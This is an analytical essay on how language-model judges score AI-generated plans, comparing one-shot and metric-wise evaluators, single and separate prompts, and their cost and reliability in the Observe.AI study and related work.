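A flawless plan for the wrong query would score 85, losing only the 15 points for query adherence. Its tools suit its instructions, its format and dependencies are correct, and it has no redundant steps. It also loses nothing for completeness, because it contains neither step of any pair in the reference plan. The best planner in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84.8. The one-shot evaluator would find no steps matching the reference plan and should grade the same plan "Extremely Bad".

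The format prompt counts invalid JSON as one violation, so an otherwise perfect four-step plan would still score 95, but the same plan is automatically "Extremely Bad" under the one-shot evaluator's rules.

The smallest Llama model's results are an example of compensation. With lineages in its prompt, it averaged 0 for format and 0 for executability, but 10.5 out of 15 for query adherence, more than half of its total of 20.27. The judge ignores format and assumes perfect execution when it scores adherence, so a plan that no software could run can still score well on that metric. The model still came last by a wide margin, so compensation didn't hide its failure at almost everything. The greater risk is that compensation hides a single fatal fault in an otherwise sound plan.

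Other evaluations limit compensation with extra rules. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, grade AI-written changes to software with weighted criteria, but add "gates" and "blockers". A gate is a condition that must hold for the work to receive any credit, such as leaving the project's existing tests alone. A blocker is an essential criterion that limits the total if it fails. With criterion scores *c*ᵢ, weights *w*ᵢ that sum to 1 and a cap κ, the score is

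- 0 if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ and κ if every gate passes but a blocker fails
- Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ otherwise

If valid JSON were a gate and query adherence a blocker with a cap of, say, 0.60, the unreadable plan's score would fall from 95 to 0, and the score of the plan for the wrong query would fall from 85 to 60. The Observe.AI study already has one gate, the program that rejects plans with cyclic dependencies before scoring.

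Partial credit is still useful for telling models apart. Four of the models Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of attempts, so a pass-or-fail score would barely separate them. With partial credit, their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one model was clearly ahead. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three ways to combine graders: a weighted score with a threshold, a requirement that every grader pass, or a mixture. Gates and blockers are a mixture, which suits plans because some faults stop a plan from working while others only slow it down.

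A fixed formula also makes the trade-offs visible. The weights may be debatable, but anyone can see them and recalculate the total. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave judges pairs of responses with pass-or-fail results on five criteria. In 1,345 of the comparisons, each response passed a criterion the other failed, and the rubric didn't state which criterion mattered more. Six open-weight models, run without extended reasoning, still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of these cases, depending on the model. The one-shot prompt similarly lets its judge decide how to weigh the criteria.

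### What code could check

Nathan and colleagues use a language model for all seven scores, although ordinary code could compute parts of several of them exactly.

| Metric | Code can check | A judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the plan parses, and whether each dependency has a placeholder | Whether a step refers to the query in words and so needs the "(query)" placeholder |
| Dependencies | Whether dependencies point only to earlier steps and match the placeholders | Whether a step needs a result that it doesn't request |
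| Redundancy | Whether each step contributes to the final step | Whether an instruction repeats an earlier filter in other words |
| Tool-usage completeness | Whether two reference steps give identical instructions to different tools | Whether the candidate contains the same pair in other words |
| Step executability | How many listed trigger phrases a T2S step contains | Whether similar phrases count, and whether a RAG step asks more than one thing |
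| Tool-prompt alignment | Whether the named tool exists | Whether the tool can do what the step asks |
| Query adherence | Nothing useful | Whether the plan would answer the query |

To find unused steps, for example, a program marks the final step, then the steps on its dependency list, then the steps on their lists, and continues until it finds no more. Any unmarked step contributes nothing to the answer. In the refund reference plan, the program would mark step 4, then steps 2 and 3, then step 1. If step 4 depended only on step 2, step 3 would remain unmarked.

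A plan can pass a code check for consistency and still not make sense. Suppose the RAG step in the refund plan had an empty dependency list and no placeholder. The list and the placeholders would match, so the check would pass, but RAG would search every conversation instead of the refund calls. Finding that error requires understanding what the step is for.

*SPIN* (2026), which plans industrial tasks, uses nearly the same plan format as the Observe.AI study and checks that a plan is structurally valid before running it. The checklist in *Prefix Executability* (2026) rejects a plan if a step names an unavailable tool, lacks a required argument or uses a value that no earlier step has produced. A metric-wise evaluator could apply these checks first, so that the judge scores only plans that software can run.

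*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) similarly separates criteria such as format and length, which allow nearly certain decisions, from criteria such as tone and helpfulness, which are harder to judge reliably. Most rubric-based judges still give every criterion the same weight. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but Anthropic points out that they tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. For example, a program that required the "(query)" placeholder in every final step would reject a plan that restates the query in full, even though the query adherence prompt explicitly allows this.

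Code is the better choice, at least for parsing. The refund draft received 20 out of 20 for format, but as printed in the paper it isn't valid JSON, for the same reason as the example plan in the one-shot prompt. If the judge received it in that form, the score should have been 10, and a parser would have found the violation.

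## One prompt for all criteria or one prompt each

A judge can score all seven metrics in one call or score each metric in a separate call. In the Observe.AI study, the scores from separate calls matched human judgements far more often. Results from other tasks are less one-sided, and some newer judges do about equally well either way.

Discussions of "holistic" and "metric-wise" judging often treat three separate choices as one: how many times to call the judge, what to measure, and whether the judge or a formula combines the results.

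| Design | Calls per plan | What the judge measures | What combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot evaluator | 1 | Closeness to the reference plan | The judge |
| Metric-wise, single prompt | 1 | Seven qualities | A formula |
| Metric-wise, separate prompts | 7 | Seven qualities | A formula |

The first and last designs differ in every column, so when they give different verdicts on a plan, we can't tell from the verdicts alone which design choice is responsible. The two metric-wise designs differ only in the number of calls, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice.

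### The test on 80 queries

For each of the 80 validation queries, Nathan and colleagues took the last three plans in the lineage. Annotators ranked the three plans on each metric, and the judge scored the same plans. The table shows how often, in percent, the judge's scores agreed with the human ranking. The first four numeric columns are for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Metric | Single prompt, with reference plan | Separate prompts, with reference plan | Single prompt, no reference plan | Separate prompts, no reference plan | GPT-5, separate prompts, with reference plan |
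|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 67.81 | 97.30 | 62.74 | 96.00 | 93.38 |
| Format | 53.85 | 94.02 | 39.21 | 93.46 | 99.23 |
| Step executability | 60.24 | 79.43 | 58.36 | 72.55 | 65.70 |
| Query adherence | 47.52 | 85.42 | 39.84 | 75.82 | 87.38 |
| Redundancy | 56.33 | 88.85 | 53.00 | 85.63 | 90.82 |
| Tool-prompt alignment | 52.94 | 81.29 | 49.02 | 65.36 | 77.37 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 42.79 | 94.12 | 11.76 | 60.13 | 94.12 |
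| Average | 54.5 | 88.6 | 44.8 | 78.4 | 86.9 |

Separate prompts did better than a single prompt on every metric. They raised the average by 34 points, with or without a reference plan, while adding a reference plan raised it by only about 10. With a reference plan, the gain from separate prompts ranged from 19 points for step executability to 51 for tool-usage completeness.

Only Claude Sonnet 4 was tested with a single prompt for all criteria. With a separate prompt for each criterion, GPT-5 did about as well as Claude, but its results don't show whether it would have done worse with a single prompt.

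### How ties affect the result

Nathan and colleagues count a comparison as correct if the judge's scores follow the human order, and they allow ties. Taken literally, this rule would give 100% to a judge that scored every plan the same.

The refund plan shows how a tie can hide a mistake. Its query adherence score appears to have stayed at 15 when the last revision changed "interactions" to "calls". Because the score didn't fall, the judge would pass this test without detecting the correction.

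The lowest figures in the table don't fit the literal rule, though. Random scores would be consistent with the human order in at least half of all pairs, but the single prompt scored only 11.76% on completeness without a reference plan. The researchers may also have counted an error whenever the judge gave different scores to two plans that people had scored equally. If so, a judge that gave every plan full marks would be right on every tied pair. Ties could be common, since a revision may change only one or two of a plan's seven qualities.

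Such ties could explain much of the 51-point gain on completeness. Under the separate completeness prompt, all three plans get full marks unless the reference plan sends the same instruction to two tools. Only about a fifth of the test queries seem to need that. Annotators who followed the same rubric would have tied the plans too. A single prompt that described completeness more loosely could lead the judge to rank plans that the annotators had tied.

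It is hard to say how much skill 94% agreement requires without knowing how a judge that always gave full marks would do on each metric.

The number of comparisons is also uncertain. Three plans per query make three pairs, so 80 queries would give 240 comparisons per metric. But five of the seven figures for separate prompts without a reference plan are exact multiples of 1/153, and 153 comparisons would come from only 51 queries. A gain of 34 points is too large to be due to chance with either sample size, but small differences between metrics may be.

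The two versions may also have differed in how much guidance they gave the judge. Each separate prompt includes instructions for turning violations or gaps into a score, and nearly all include worked examples. Nathan and colleagues describe the single prompt only as defining all seven metrics and asking for unweighted scores with a rationale. They also tuned the metric-wise evaluator on these 80 queries, which may have favoured the version they kept. The result is good evidence that their seven prompts beat their one prompt, but weaker evidence that splitting a prompt always helps.

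### Separate calls on instruction-following tasks

Separate calls also did better in a second test. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked judges whether a model's response met requirements in the user's instructions, such as a length limit or a tone. The judge checked either the whole list of requirements in one call or one requirement per call. The table gives the results when the judge explained its reasoning before deciding, as the Observe.AI judge does. The figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the response met and its accuracy on those it failed, so guessing scores 50%.

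| Type of instruction | Qwen2.5-32B, one call | Qwen2.5-32B, separate calls | GPT-4.1, one call | GPT-4.1, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several requirements at once | 66.71 | 74.19 | 69.59 | 82.90 |
| Requirements with conditions or a set order | 77.06 | 83.17 | 74.60 | 80.83 |
| Conversation over several turns | 60.90 | 76.80 | 57.88 | 83.48 |
| Standing instructions in a system prompt | 74.94 | 75.34 | 79.67 | 81.45 |
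| Overall | 69.90 | 77.38 | 70.44 | 82.17 |

Using separate calls instead of one improved overall results by 7 points for Qwen and 12 for GPT-4.1, but the gain varied a lot by type of instruction. On conversations, GPT-4.1 was barely better than guessing with one call and gained 26 points from separate calls. On standing instructions, it gained less than 2 points.

Separate calls also brought the judges' scores closer together. Three judges graded the same responses from a small Qwen model. With one call and no written reasoning, the share of requirements they considered met ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate calls and written reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%. The published ranges don't show how much of the narrowing came from the reasoning.

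The benchmark favors separate calls because of how Pan and colleagues built it. Four judges first checked each list in a single call, and the researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed, so at least one judge had got each remaining case wrong in that single call. The four judges then checked these cases one at a time, and wherever they now agreed, their answer became the correct label. This produced 2,034 of the benchmark's 3,486 labels. Two reasoning models settled the others after reading the four judges' explanations.

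As a result, the benchmark leaves out the cases that judges handle easily in one call, and it takes most of its labels from separate calls. Human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of 160 labels, so the labels aren't arbitrary. But the gap between the two methods would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of requirements.

### Newer judges show little difference

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares the two methods without that selection and with more recent models. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which all reasoned before answering. They made 5,003 judgements on 1,021 texts from nine sets with human ratings, including chemistry answers, learners' essays and chatbot replies. Both methods used the same wording for each criterion.

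Three judges and nine sets of texts make 27 comparisons. The single call was more accurate in 13, separate calls were more accurate in 11, and the other three were exact ties. Only four of the differences were statistically clear:

| Judge | Texts | Accuracy with one call minus accuracy with separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Learners' essays | +5.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learners' essays | +6.1 points |
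| GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers to long-form questions | −5.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Assistant replies | −4.5 points |

After correction for 27 comparisons, only the two gains on essays remained significant in the study's main test. On average across all nine sets, the single call did better than separate calls by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Without the essays, Luna and Gemini did slightly better with separate calls, but the differences could be due to chance.

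The two methods produced similar averages, but many individual verdicts differed. Luna's verdict changed on 24.3% of the judgements, DeepSeek's on 22.6% and Gemini's on 11.6%. Some of that is randomness, because repeating an identical single call changed 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of their verdicts, respectively. Switching methods changed more verdicts than that, but it corrected about as many as it made wrong. A developer who compares planners by average score may hardly notice the difference, but one who accepts or rejects individual plans would see many decisions change.

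Several things could explain why this study found so little difference when the other two found a lot. Its judges are newer and may handle a long list of criteria better. The study also kept the wording of the criteria constant, which the Observe.AI study may not have done. But none of its texts were plans, and a rubric for plans may be harder to apply in one call than a rubric for essays.

### Why criteria might interfere with each other

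One reason to use a separate prompt for each criterion is the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one quality, or of the whole, affects the scores for others. Psychologists have documented it in human raters since 1920. When one prompt covers all the criteria, a language model writes its scores one after another, and each score depends partly on the text before it. If the judge has just written that a plan's format is poor, it may be more likely to also give the plan a low score for redundancy.

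Separate prompts remove that route, and the Observe.AI results suggest that they can give the same plans very different scores on different criteria. When the planners' prompts contained no lineages, Claude Sonnet 4's plans had the highest average of all 14 planners for tool-prompt alignment (16.67 out of 20) and the second-lowest for format (10.91 out of 20). A strong halo would have pulled those two scores closer together.

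But each separate call still includes the whole plan, so the judge's general impression of it can affect every score. The refund draft may be an example. It lost points on all four metrics for which the judge is also given the reference plan, and on none of the other three. Two of those losses, on alignment and executability, had no clear basis in the published rules. An unfavorable comparison with the reference plan may have lowered scores that should have depended only on the draft's own steps. One plan can't establish this, but a developer could test for it by worsening one quality in each of many plans and checking whether the other scores change.

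A halo can even raise agreement with people. Human raters have halos too, so a judge that lets its score for one quality influence the others may match human scores better than one that scores each quality independently. The essay results could be a case of this. With the whole rubric in one prompt, Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Its accuracy became more similar across traits, as it might if one overall impression influenced every score. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that Luna graded the essays too harshly under both methods, but less so with a single call.

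Pan and colleagues propose another explanation, that a judge with a long list to check is more likely to miss something on it. If so, separate calls should help more when the list is longer, but their own results show little sign of this. In the benchmarks they drew on, the instructions in conversations gained the most from separate calls and had an average of 4.5 requirements each, while standing instructions gained the least and had an average of 4.9.

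The newer judges rarely skipped a criterion. In about 5,000 judgements with a single call, DeepSeek left out one criterion and judged another twice, and the other two judges made no such errors. All three used fewer reasoning tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per criterion with single calls. Luna used about half as many in total as with separate calls, and Gemini and DeepSeek used about two-thirds as many. Single calls therefore cost less, without a consistent loss of accuracy.

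When a judge scores plans, the instructions for different criteria may conflict. With all seven sets of Observe.AI rules in one prompt, the judge would have to assume that every tool can do what the step asks when scoring step executability, then question that assumption when scoring tool-prompt alignment. It would also have to ignore the format for one score and grade it for another. Criteria such as "grammar" and "vocabulary" don't conflict in this way, so separate prompts may help more with this plan rubric than with an essay rubric.

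The order of the criteria can also matter in a single prompt. The judge scores the first criterion before writing anything about the others, and scores the last after explaining all the earlier scores. If format always comes first of the seven criteria, a harsh view of it could influence the six later scores, while a harsh view of the last criterion could influence no other score. The usual remedy is to repeat the call with the criteria shuffled and average the scores. This evens out the effect of position but doesn't remove the halo effect. Seven shuffled calls also save nothing over seven separate ones, since the number of calls is the same and each prompt is longer.

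### A judge can miss what a plan leaves out

Some errors depend on what the judge examines rather than on how many calls it makes. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge to one call and varied what it broke into parts. The judge labeled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference answer, and correct but incomplete answers counted as partially supported.

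Zhang compared four prompts. The first required the judge to list the claims in the candidate answer and check each against the reference. The second required it to list the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covered them. The third required both lists. The fourth was a holistic rubric of qualities such as correctness and completeness, with an instruction not to break the answer into claims.

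The table gives accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations. Half of the candidates were exact copies of the reference, and the rest contained only the first half of the reference's short answers.

| What the judge listed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the candidate | 77.75% | 56.50% | 55.00% |
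| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 85.00% | 72.00% | 69.75% |
| Claims in the reference | 97.50% | 93.25% | 86.75% |
| Both | 90.00% | 80.25% | 75.50% |

The holistic rubric beat the list of candidate claims by 7 to 16 points, including on a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every claim in an incomplete answer may be true, so a judge that checks only those claims finds nothing wrong. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it worked through the reference. Zhang wrote two more versions of the candidate-side prompt, one of which explicitly asked for completeness, but on a small sample Claude Opus 4.6 still did worse with every candidate-side version than with any version of the holistic rubric.

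The holistic rubric led by 2 to 7 points on QAMPARI, where each answer is a list. But on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, listing the candidate's claims was at least as accurate for every judge and up to 3 points better. A misconception appears in the answer as a claim, so checking the claims can reveal it.

These results also depend on a strict standard of completeness, which the reference-side prompt matches almost exactly. Whether an omission counts as an error depends on what the label is meant to measure. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand under a looser standard, the list of candidate claims did slightly better than the holistic rubric for every judge.

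Like the list of candidate claims, five of the seven plan metrics don't reveal omissions. Alignment, format, executability, dependencies and redundancy assess only the steps that a plan contains. Both steps of the refund draft can pass all five, and these checks wouldn't lead the judge to notice that the plan never uses T2S to find out why customers are unhappy. Splitting the metrics into separate calls doesn't help, because none of the five checks for missing steps. Query adherence can catch an omission if the judge thinks of it, and completeness catches one particular kind. The one-shot evaluator checks for omissions more directly, since recall requires it to go through the reference plan step by step.

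Zhang's results also give some evidence that tasks in the same call can interfere with each other. A judge that listed the claims in both the answer and the reference found fewer omissions than one that listed only the reference claims, even though it had all the information it needed. The share of incomplete answers recognised fell from 95% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 87% to 61% for GPT-4.1. The second task may have distracted the judge, or a list of correct claims may have made the answer look better than it was. The one-shot evaluator may have the same problem, since it asks for precision and recall in one call.

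### What separate calls cost

Scoring 500 plans from each of 14 planners, under two planner prompts, takes 14,000 calls with a single prompt and 98,000 with separate ones. The bill grows much less than that. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports these costs for its 5,003 judgements:

| Judge | One call per text | One call per criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | 1.82 |
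| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | 1.23 |

Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the judge's output, which includes a verdict and an explanation for every criterion under either method. The single call reduced that output by only about a third. Providers also charge less for text repeated across requests, such as fixed instructions at the start of a prompt. Without that discount, separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much for Luna.

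The cost ratio tends to rise with the number of criteria. The chemistry answers had an average of 6.8 criteria each, close to the seven plan metrics, and separate calls to Luna cost 2.33 times as much as a single call. For a plan evaluator with a similar balance of input and output, a reasonable first guess is that separate calls would double the cost. The choice of judge affects cost more, since Gemini cost 11 times as much as Luna with separate calls.

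Separate calls also lose less data when they fail, because each returns only one judgement. Nine of DeepSeek's separate calls failed, losing nine judgements, while five of its calls covering all criteria failed and lost 24. Time need not be a problem, since the seven separate calls for a plan are independent and can run at once.

### When to use each

Separate prompts are the safer choice for the Observe.AI rubric because its metrics require the judge to make conflicting assumptions. In the only direct test on plans, separate prompts outperformed a single prompt by a wide margin, though the size of that margin is doubtful. Separate prompts also suit developers who want to know what is wrong with a plan, because a redundancy score is less useful if it partly reflects the format. They probably help most with older or weaker judges.

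A single prompt makes more sense when the judge is a recent reasoning model, the criteria don't conflict, and the developer needs only averages over many plans. The essay results suggest that it can even be more accurate when the criteria are closely related. A developer can check this by running both methods on a few dozen plans that people have already graded. The check should include a judge that always gives full marks, so that agreement from tied scores isn't mistaken for accurate judging.

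Intermediate designs can use code to check the parts of format, dependencies and redundancy that follow fixed rules, which leaves less for the judge to check. One call to the judge could then cover the metrics that concern individual steps, and another could go through the reference plan to look for omissions. This would separate checking existing steps from searching for missing ones, two tasks that hurt accuracy when combined in Zhang's test.

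The procedure that Pan and colleagues used to label their benchmark suggests another compromise. Several judges each score all the criteria in one call, and only the criteria they disagree on get separate calls. This limits the extra calls to the difficult cases, but it can't correct an error that all the judges make.

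## Where the two evaluators disagree about the same planners

The two evaluators in the Observe.AI study rank the same planner last but different planners first. OpenAI's o3-mini ranks first with the one-shot evaluator and 13th of 14 with the metric-wise evaluator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest metric-wise total, but the one-shot evaluator gives only a fifth of its plans one of the top two grades.

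The table shows the results that Nathan and colleagues published for prompts without lineages.

| Planner | A+ rate | Rank | Metric-wise total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 49.75% | 1 | 74.06 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 41.12% | 2 | 82.82 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.98% | 3 | 82.78 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.46% | 4 | 82.06 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.95% | 5 | 77.98 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.81% | 6 | 82.50 | 5 |
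| Nova Pro | 19.80% | 7= | 82.70 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.80% | 7= | 83.33 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.26% | 9 | 81.11 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 16.24% | 10 | 76.05 | 10 |
| Nova Micro | 15.74% | 11 | 82.07 | 6 |
| Nova Lite | 13.71% | 12 | 75.14 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.58% | 13 | 75.84 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00% | 14 | 56.79 | 14 |

o3-mini ranks below Llama 3.2 3B by metric-wise total, even though Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model whose A+ rate is about a ninth of o3-mini's. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are the only strong planners with the same rank on both lists.

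### How closely the rankings agree

The study doesn't report a correlation between its two rankings, but Spearman's ρ calculated from the published tables is 0.44 without lineages and 0.55 with them.

A few planners strongly affect ρ. Without lineages, o3-mini alone accounts for more than half of the squared rank differences, and dropping it raises ρ to 0.73. But the weakest planners inflate the agreement, because almost any evaluator would rank them near the bottom. Dropping the three planners with the lowest A+ rates lowers ρ to 0.06, so for the 11 planners that a developer might seriously consider, one ranking is almost no guide to the other.

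Which grades the one-shot ranking counts has little effect on the correlation. ρ is 0.45 using the share of plans graded "Good" or better, and 0.48 using the share graded "Acceptable" or better. The small number of planners creates more uncertainty. If the 14 planners were a random sample, a correlation of 0.44 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

Overall and separate scores usually agree better than this when people or models grade essays. According to *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, scores for different aspects of an essay tend to correlate strongly with each other and with the overall score. A language model's overall score sometimes matched human scores for an aspect better than the model's score for that aspect did. The scores may correlate because good writers tend to be good at most aspects of writing,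 and because of the halo effect.

Planning skills don't correlate as closely. The next table shows the correlation between the planners' A+ rates and their average scores on each metric, again calculated from the results without lineages.

| Metric | Points | Correlation with A+ rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-prompt alignment | 20 | 0.78 |
| Query adherence | 15 | 0.72 |
| Dependencies | 10 | 0.65 |
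| Redundancy | 10 | 0.39 |
| Step executability | 15 | 0.13 |
| Format | 20 | −0.01 |
| Tool-usage completeness | 10 | −0.22 |

The first three metrics measure properties that also determine whether a step matches the reference plan, such as its tool and its dependencies. The last three are worth 45 of the 100 points, and their correlation with the A+ rate is either close to zero or slightly negative. Completeness has a negative correlation partly because the two smallest Llama models have the highest completeness scores.

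Format also affects the ranking more than you would expect from its 20 points, because planners differ so much on it. Without the smallest Llama model, average format scores range from 10.91 to 17.90. Query adherence is worth 15 points, but its averages range only from 11.64 to 13.37. A planner can therefore move several places in the ranking because of its format score, but hardly at all because of its adherence score.

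### How precise the A+ rates are

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the A+ rates appear to come from 197 queries rather than the stated 500. The results for groups of queries also suggest 197, since nearly all of their percentages fit the group sizes in the third column.

| Groups of queries | Stated sizes | Sizes that fit the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, subjective | 241, 259 | 95, 102 |
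| Simple, compound | 269, 231 | 106, 91 |
| Reference plan of 1–4 steps, 5–15 steps | 358, 142 | 141, 56 |
| Longest chain of 0, 1, 2, 3 or more dependencies | 88, 203, 140, 69 | 28, 86, 54, 29 |

Each set in the third column adds up to 197. In the first three rows, the stated sizes equal the fitting sizes scaled to a total of 500 and rounded. For example, 95/197 of 500 rounds to 241. A few of Nova Lite's percentages don't fit, but the other 13 planners' do.

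The sizes also resemble those of a separate set of 200 queries that Nathan and colleagues released publicly. That set has 95 objective and 105 subjective queries, 106 simple and 94 compound queries, and 142 queries with short reference plans and 58 with long ones. Removing three queries could produce the sizes in the first three rows. According to the paper, however, its main results come from different queries, so this resemblance doesn't establish where the 197 came from.

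For a share *p* of *n* plans, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 197 plans, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 5.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 500 plans, it would be 4.4 and 3.5. The 30-point gap between these two planners is too large to be chance, but o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o, 8.6 points or 17 plans, is less certain. The margin of error on that lead would be nearly 10 points if the two planners had been given different queries. They were given the same ones, which probably makes the margin smaller, but calculating it would require the grade for each plan.

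Lower in the ranking, the order is mostly guesswork because seven planners, from Llama 4 Maverick to Nova Lite, are within 14 plans of each other. Comparisons within small groups are even less reliable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 with lineages has the highest A+ rate on queries with no dependencies, at 25%, but that is 7 of 28 plans, with a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points.

The metric-wise totals must have margins too, but the study doesn't publish the spread of scores needed to calculate them.

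The results for 100 of the public queries don't provide an independent check. With 100 plans per planner, every share should be a whole-number percentage, yet o3-mini's A+ rate is 51.24%. That rate, its other one-shot results, its metric-wise total and its seven metric scores are all about 3% higher than in the main results. A new sample of queries would be very unlikely to raise every figure by the same proportion.

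### Changing the judge also changes the ranking

A low correlation between evaluators is less surprising if each evaluator's own ranking is unstable. To test this, Nathan and colleagues had both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 grade each planner's plans for 50 queries, without lineages, and compared the two judges' rankings of the 14 planners.

| What stays the same | What changes | Correlation between rankings |
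|---|---|---|
| Metric-wise evaluator | Judge | 0.60 |
| One-shot evaluator | Judge | 0.52 |
| Judge (Claude Sonnet 4) | Evaluator | 0.44 |

On these figures, changing the judge alters the ranking almost as much as changing the evaluator, but the comparison is rough. The first two rows use only 50 queries, so chance alone would lower the correlation between two judges. The one-shot result also uses average scores rather than A+ rates. With only fourteen planners, the difference between 0.60 and 0.44 could be due to chance.

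A correlation of 0.60 supports the claim that the judges broadly agree about which planners are strong and which are weak. This is weaker than the researchers' claim that their conclusions are robust to the choice of judge. The one-shot correlation of 0.52 isn't statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.059).

Agreement between the judges varies by metric. It is highest for dependencies (0.84), query adherence (0.79) and tool-prompt alignment (0.72), which are also the three metrics that correlate best with the A+ rate. It is between 0.54 and 0.58 for format, executability and redundancy, and only 0.35 for completeness, which the researchers attribute to the small number of queries that need both T2S and RAG. The metrics that make the two evaluators rank planners differently are therefore also among those whose scores depend most on which judge is used.

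Judges can agree much more closely on other tasks. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) had three judges from different companies grade 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Each judge first gave every response one overall score, then answered yes or no to about 13 specific criteria instead. With overall scores, the judges' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.986, but the two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. With the criteria, the correlation rose to 0.998, and 14 models had the same rank.

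After Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed about a third of the criteria, all three judges agreed on every rank. The filters removed criteria that all models passed or all failed, and some that the two best models failed and the worst passed. Because the researchers applied these filters to the same 16 models, mostly with the same three judges, the perfect agreement may not carry over to new models, but this concern doesn't apply to the 0.998.

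Yes-or-no criteria might help with plans too, but *Prosa* also had 20 times as many test items as the 50-query comparison. Its models were easier to separate, with an average gap of more than 2 points between neighbours in the ranking. In the Observe.AI study, seven planners have metric-wise totals within 1.3 points of each other.

The planning results are closer to those for marketing ideas, where there is less agreement about quality. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often changed the order of the models. It recommends using judges from several companies and ordering the models by their median rank.

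### Opposite verdicts on the same change

The evaluators can also disagree about whether a change to a planner's prompt improves its plans. The prompt with lineages instructs the planner to write a first plan, revise it and return the whole series, as in the prompt's examples. Of the 14 planners, six have a higher A+ rate with this prompt, five have a lower one and three are unchanged. By metric-wise total, only three improve and 11 get worse.

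The two evaluators disagree most about three planners whose A+ rates rise while their totals fall. The last two columns show how much of the change in each total comes from completeness and how much comes from the other six metrics.

| Planner | Change in A+ rate | Change in total | From completeness | From other metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +4.57 points (9 plans) | −1.35 | −1.09 | −0.26 |
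| Nova Micro | +5.07 points (10 plans) | −4.79 | −5.61 | +0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | +1.52 points (3 plans) | −1.34 | −3.29 | +1.95 |

(The metric-wise tables list the last planner as Llama 3.3 70B, while the one-shot tables and the list of models call it Llama 3 70B.)

Completeness causes most of this conflict. Without it, Nova Micro and Llama 3 70B would have improved on both evaluators, and GPT-4o's total would have barely moved. The completeness scores probably come from only about 41 queries, so whether the new prompt looks better or worse depends on a small part of the test. The increases in the A+ rate are also small enough to be due to chance.

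The evaluators agree when the change is large. With lineages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 21 more A+ plans and gains 1.47 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku has 11 fewer and loses 10.79 points. The smallest Llama model loses 36.5 points, possibly because it could not handle a prompt that asks for several plans in a row.

The two evaluators also disagree about which queries are harder, but this disagreement disappears with a different cut-off for the one-shot grades. Objective queries ask for facts such as counts, and subjective ones ask about matters such as customers' feelings. Without lineages, nine of the 14 planners have a higher A+ rate on objective queries, but nine have a higher metric-wise total on subjective ones. If the one-shot results count every plan graded "Acceptable" or better, 13 of the 14 planners do better on subjective queries. Plans for subjective queries seem to be excellent less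 often but passable more often, which raises their average score but not their A+ rate.

### Four variants of the refund plan

Small changes to one plan show how a planner can have a high total and a low A+ rate. In the refund reference plan, step 1 fetches the calls, steps 2 and 3 send the same question to RAG and T2S, and step 4 combines the answers. The table gives hand-assigned scores for four variants under the published rules, with a range where the rules leave room for judgement.

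| Variant | What changes | F1 | One-shot grade | Metric-wise total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing branch | The plan stops after step 2 and never asks T2S about unhappiness | 67% | Acceptable | 87.5 to 95 |
| Alternative route | Step 3 asks T2S directly about refund-related calls over 30 minutes, without using the IDs from step 1 | 75% | Acceptable | 97.5 to 100 |
| Merged steps | One T2S step does the work of steps 1 and 3 | 57% | Bad | 91.7 to 100 |
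| Invalid JSON | A bracket is missing | Not used | Extremely Bad | 95 |

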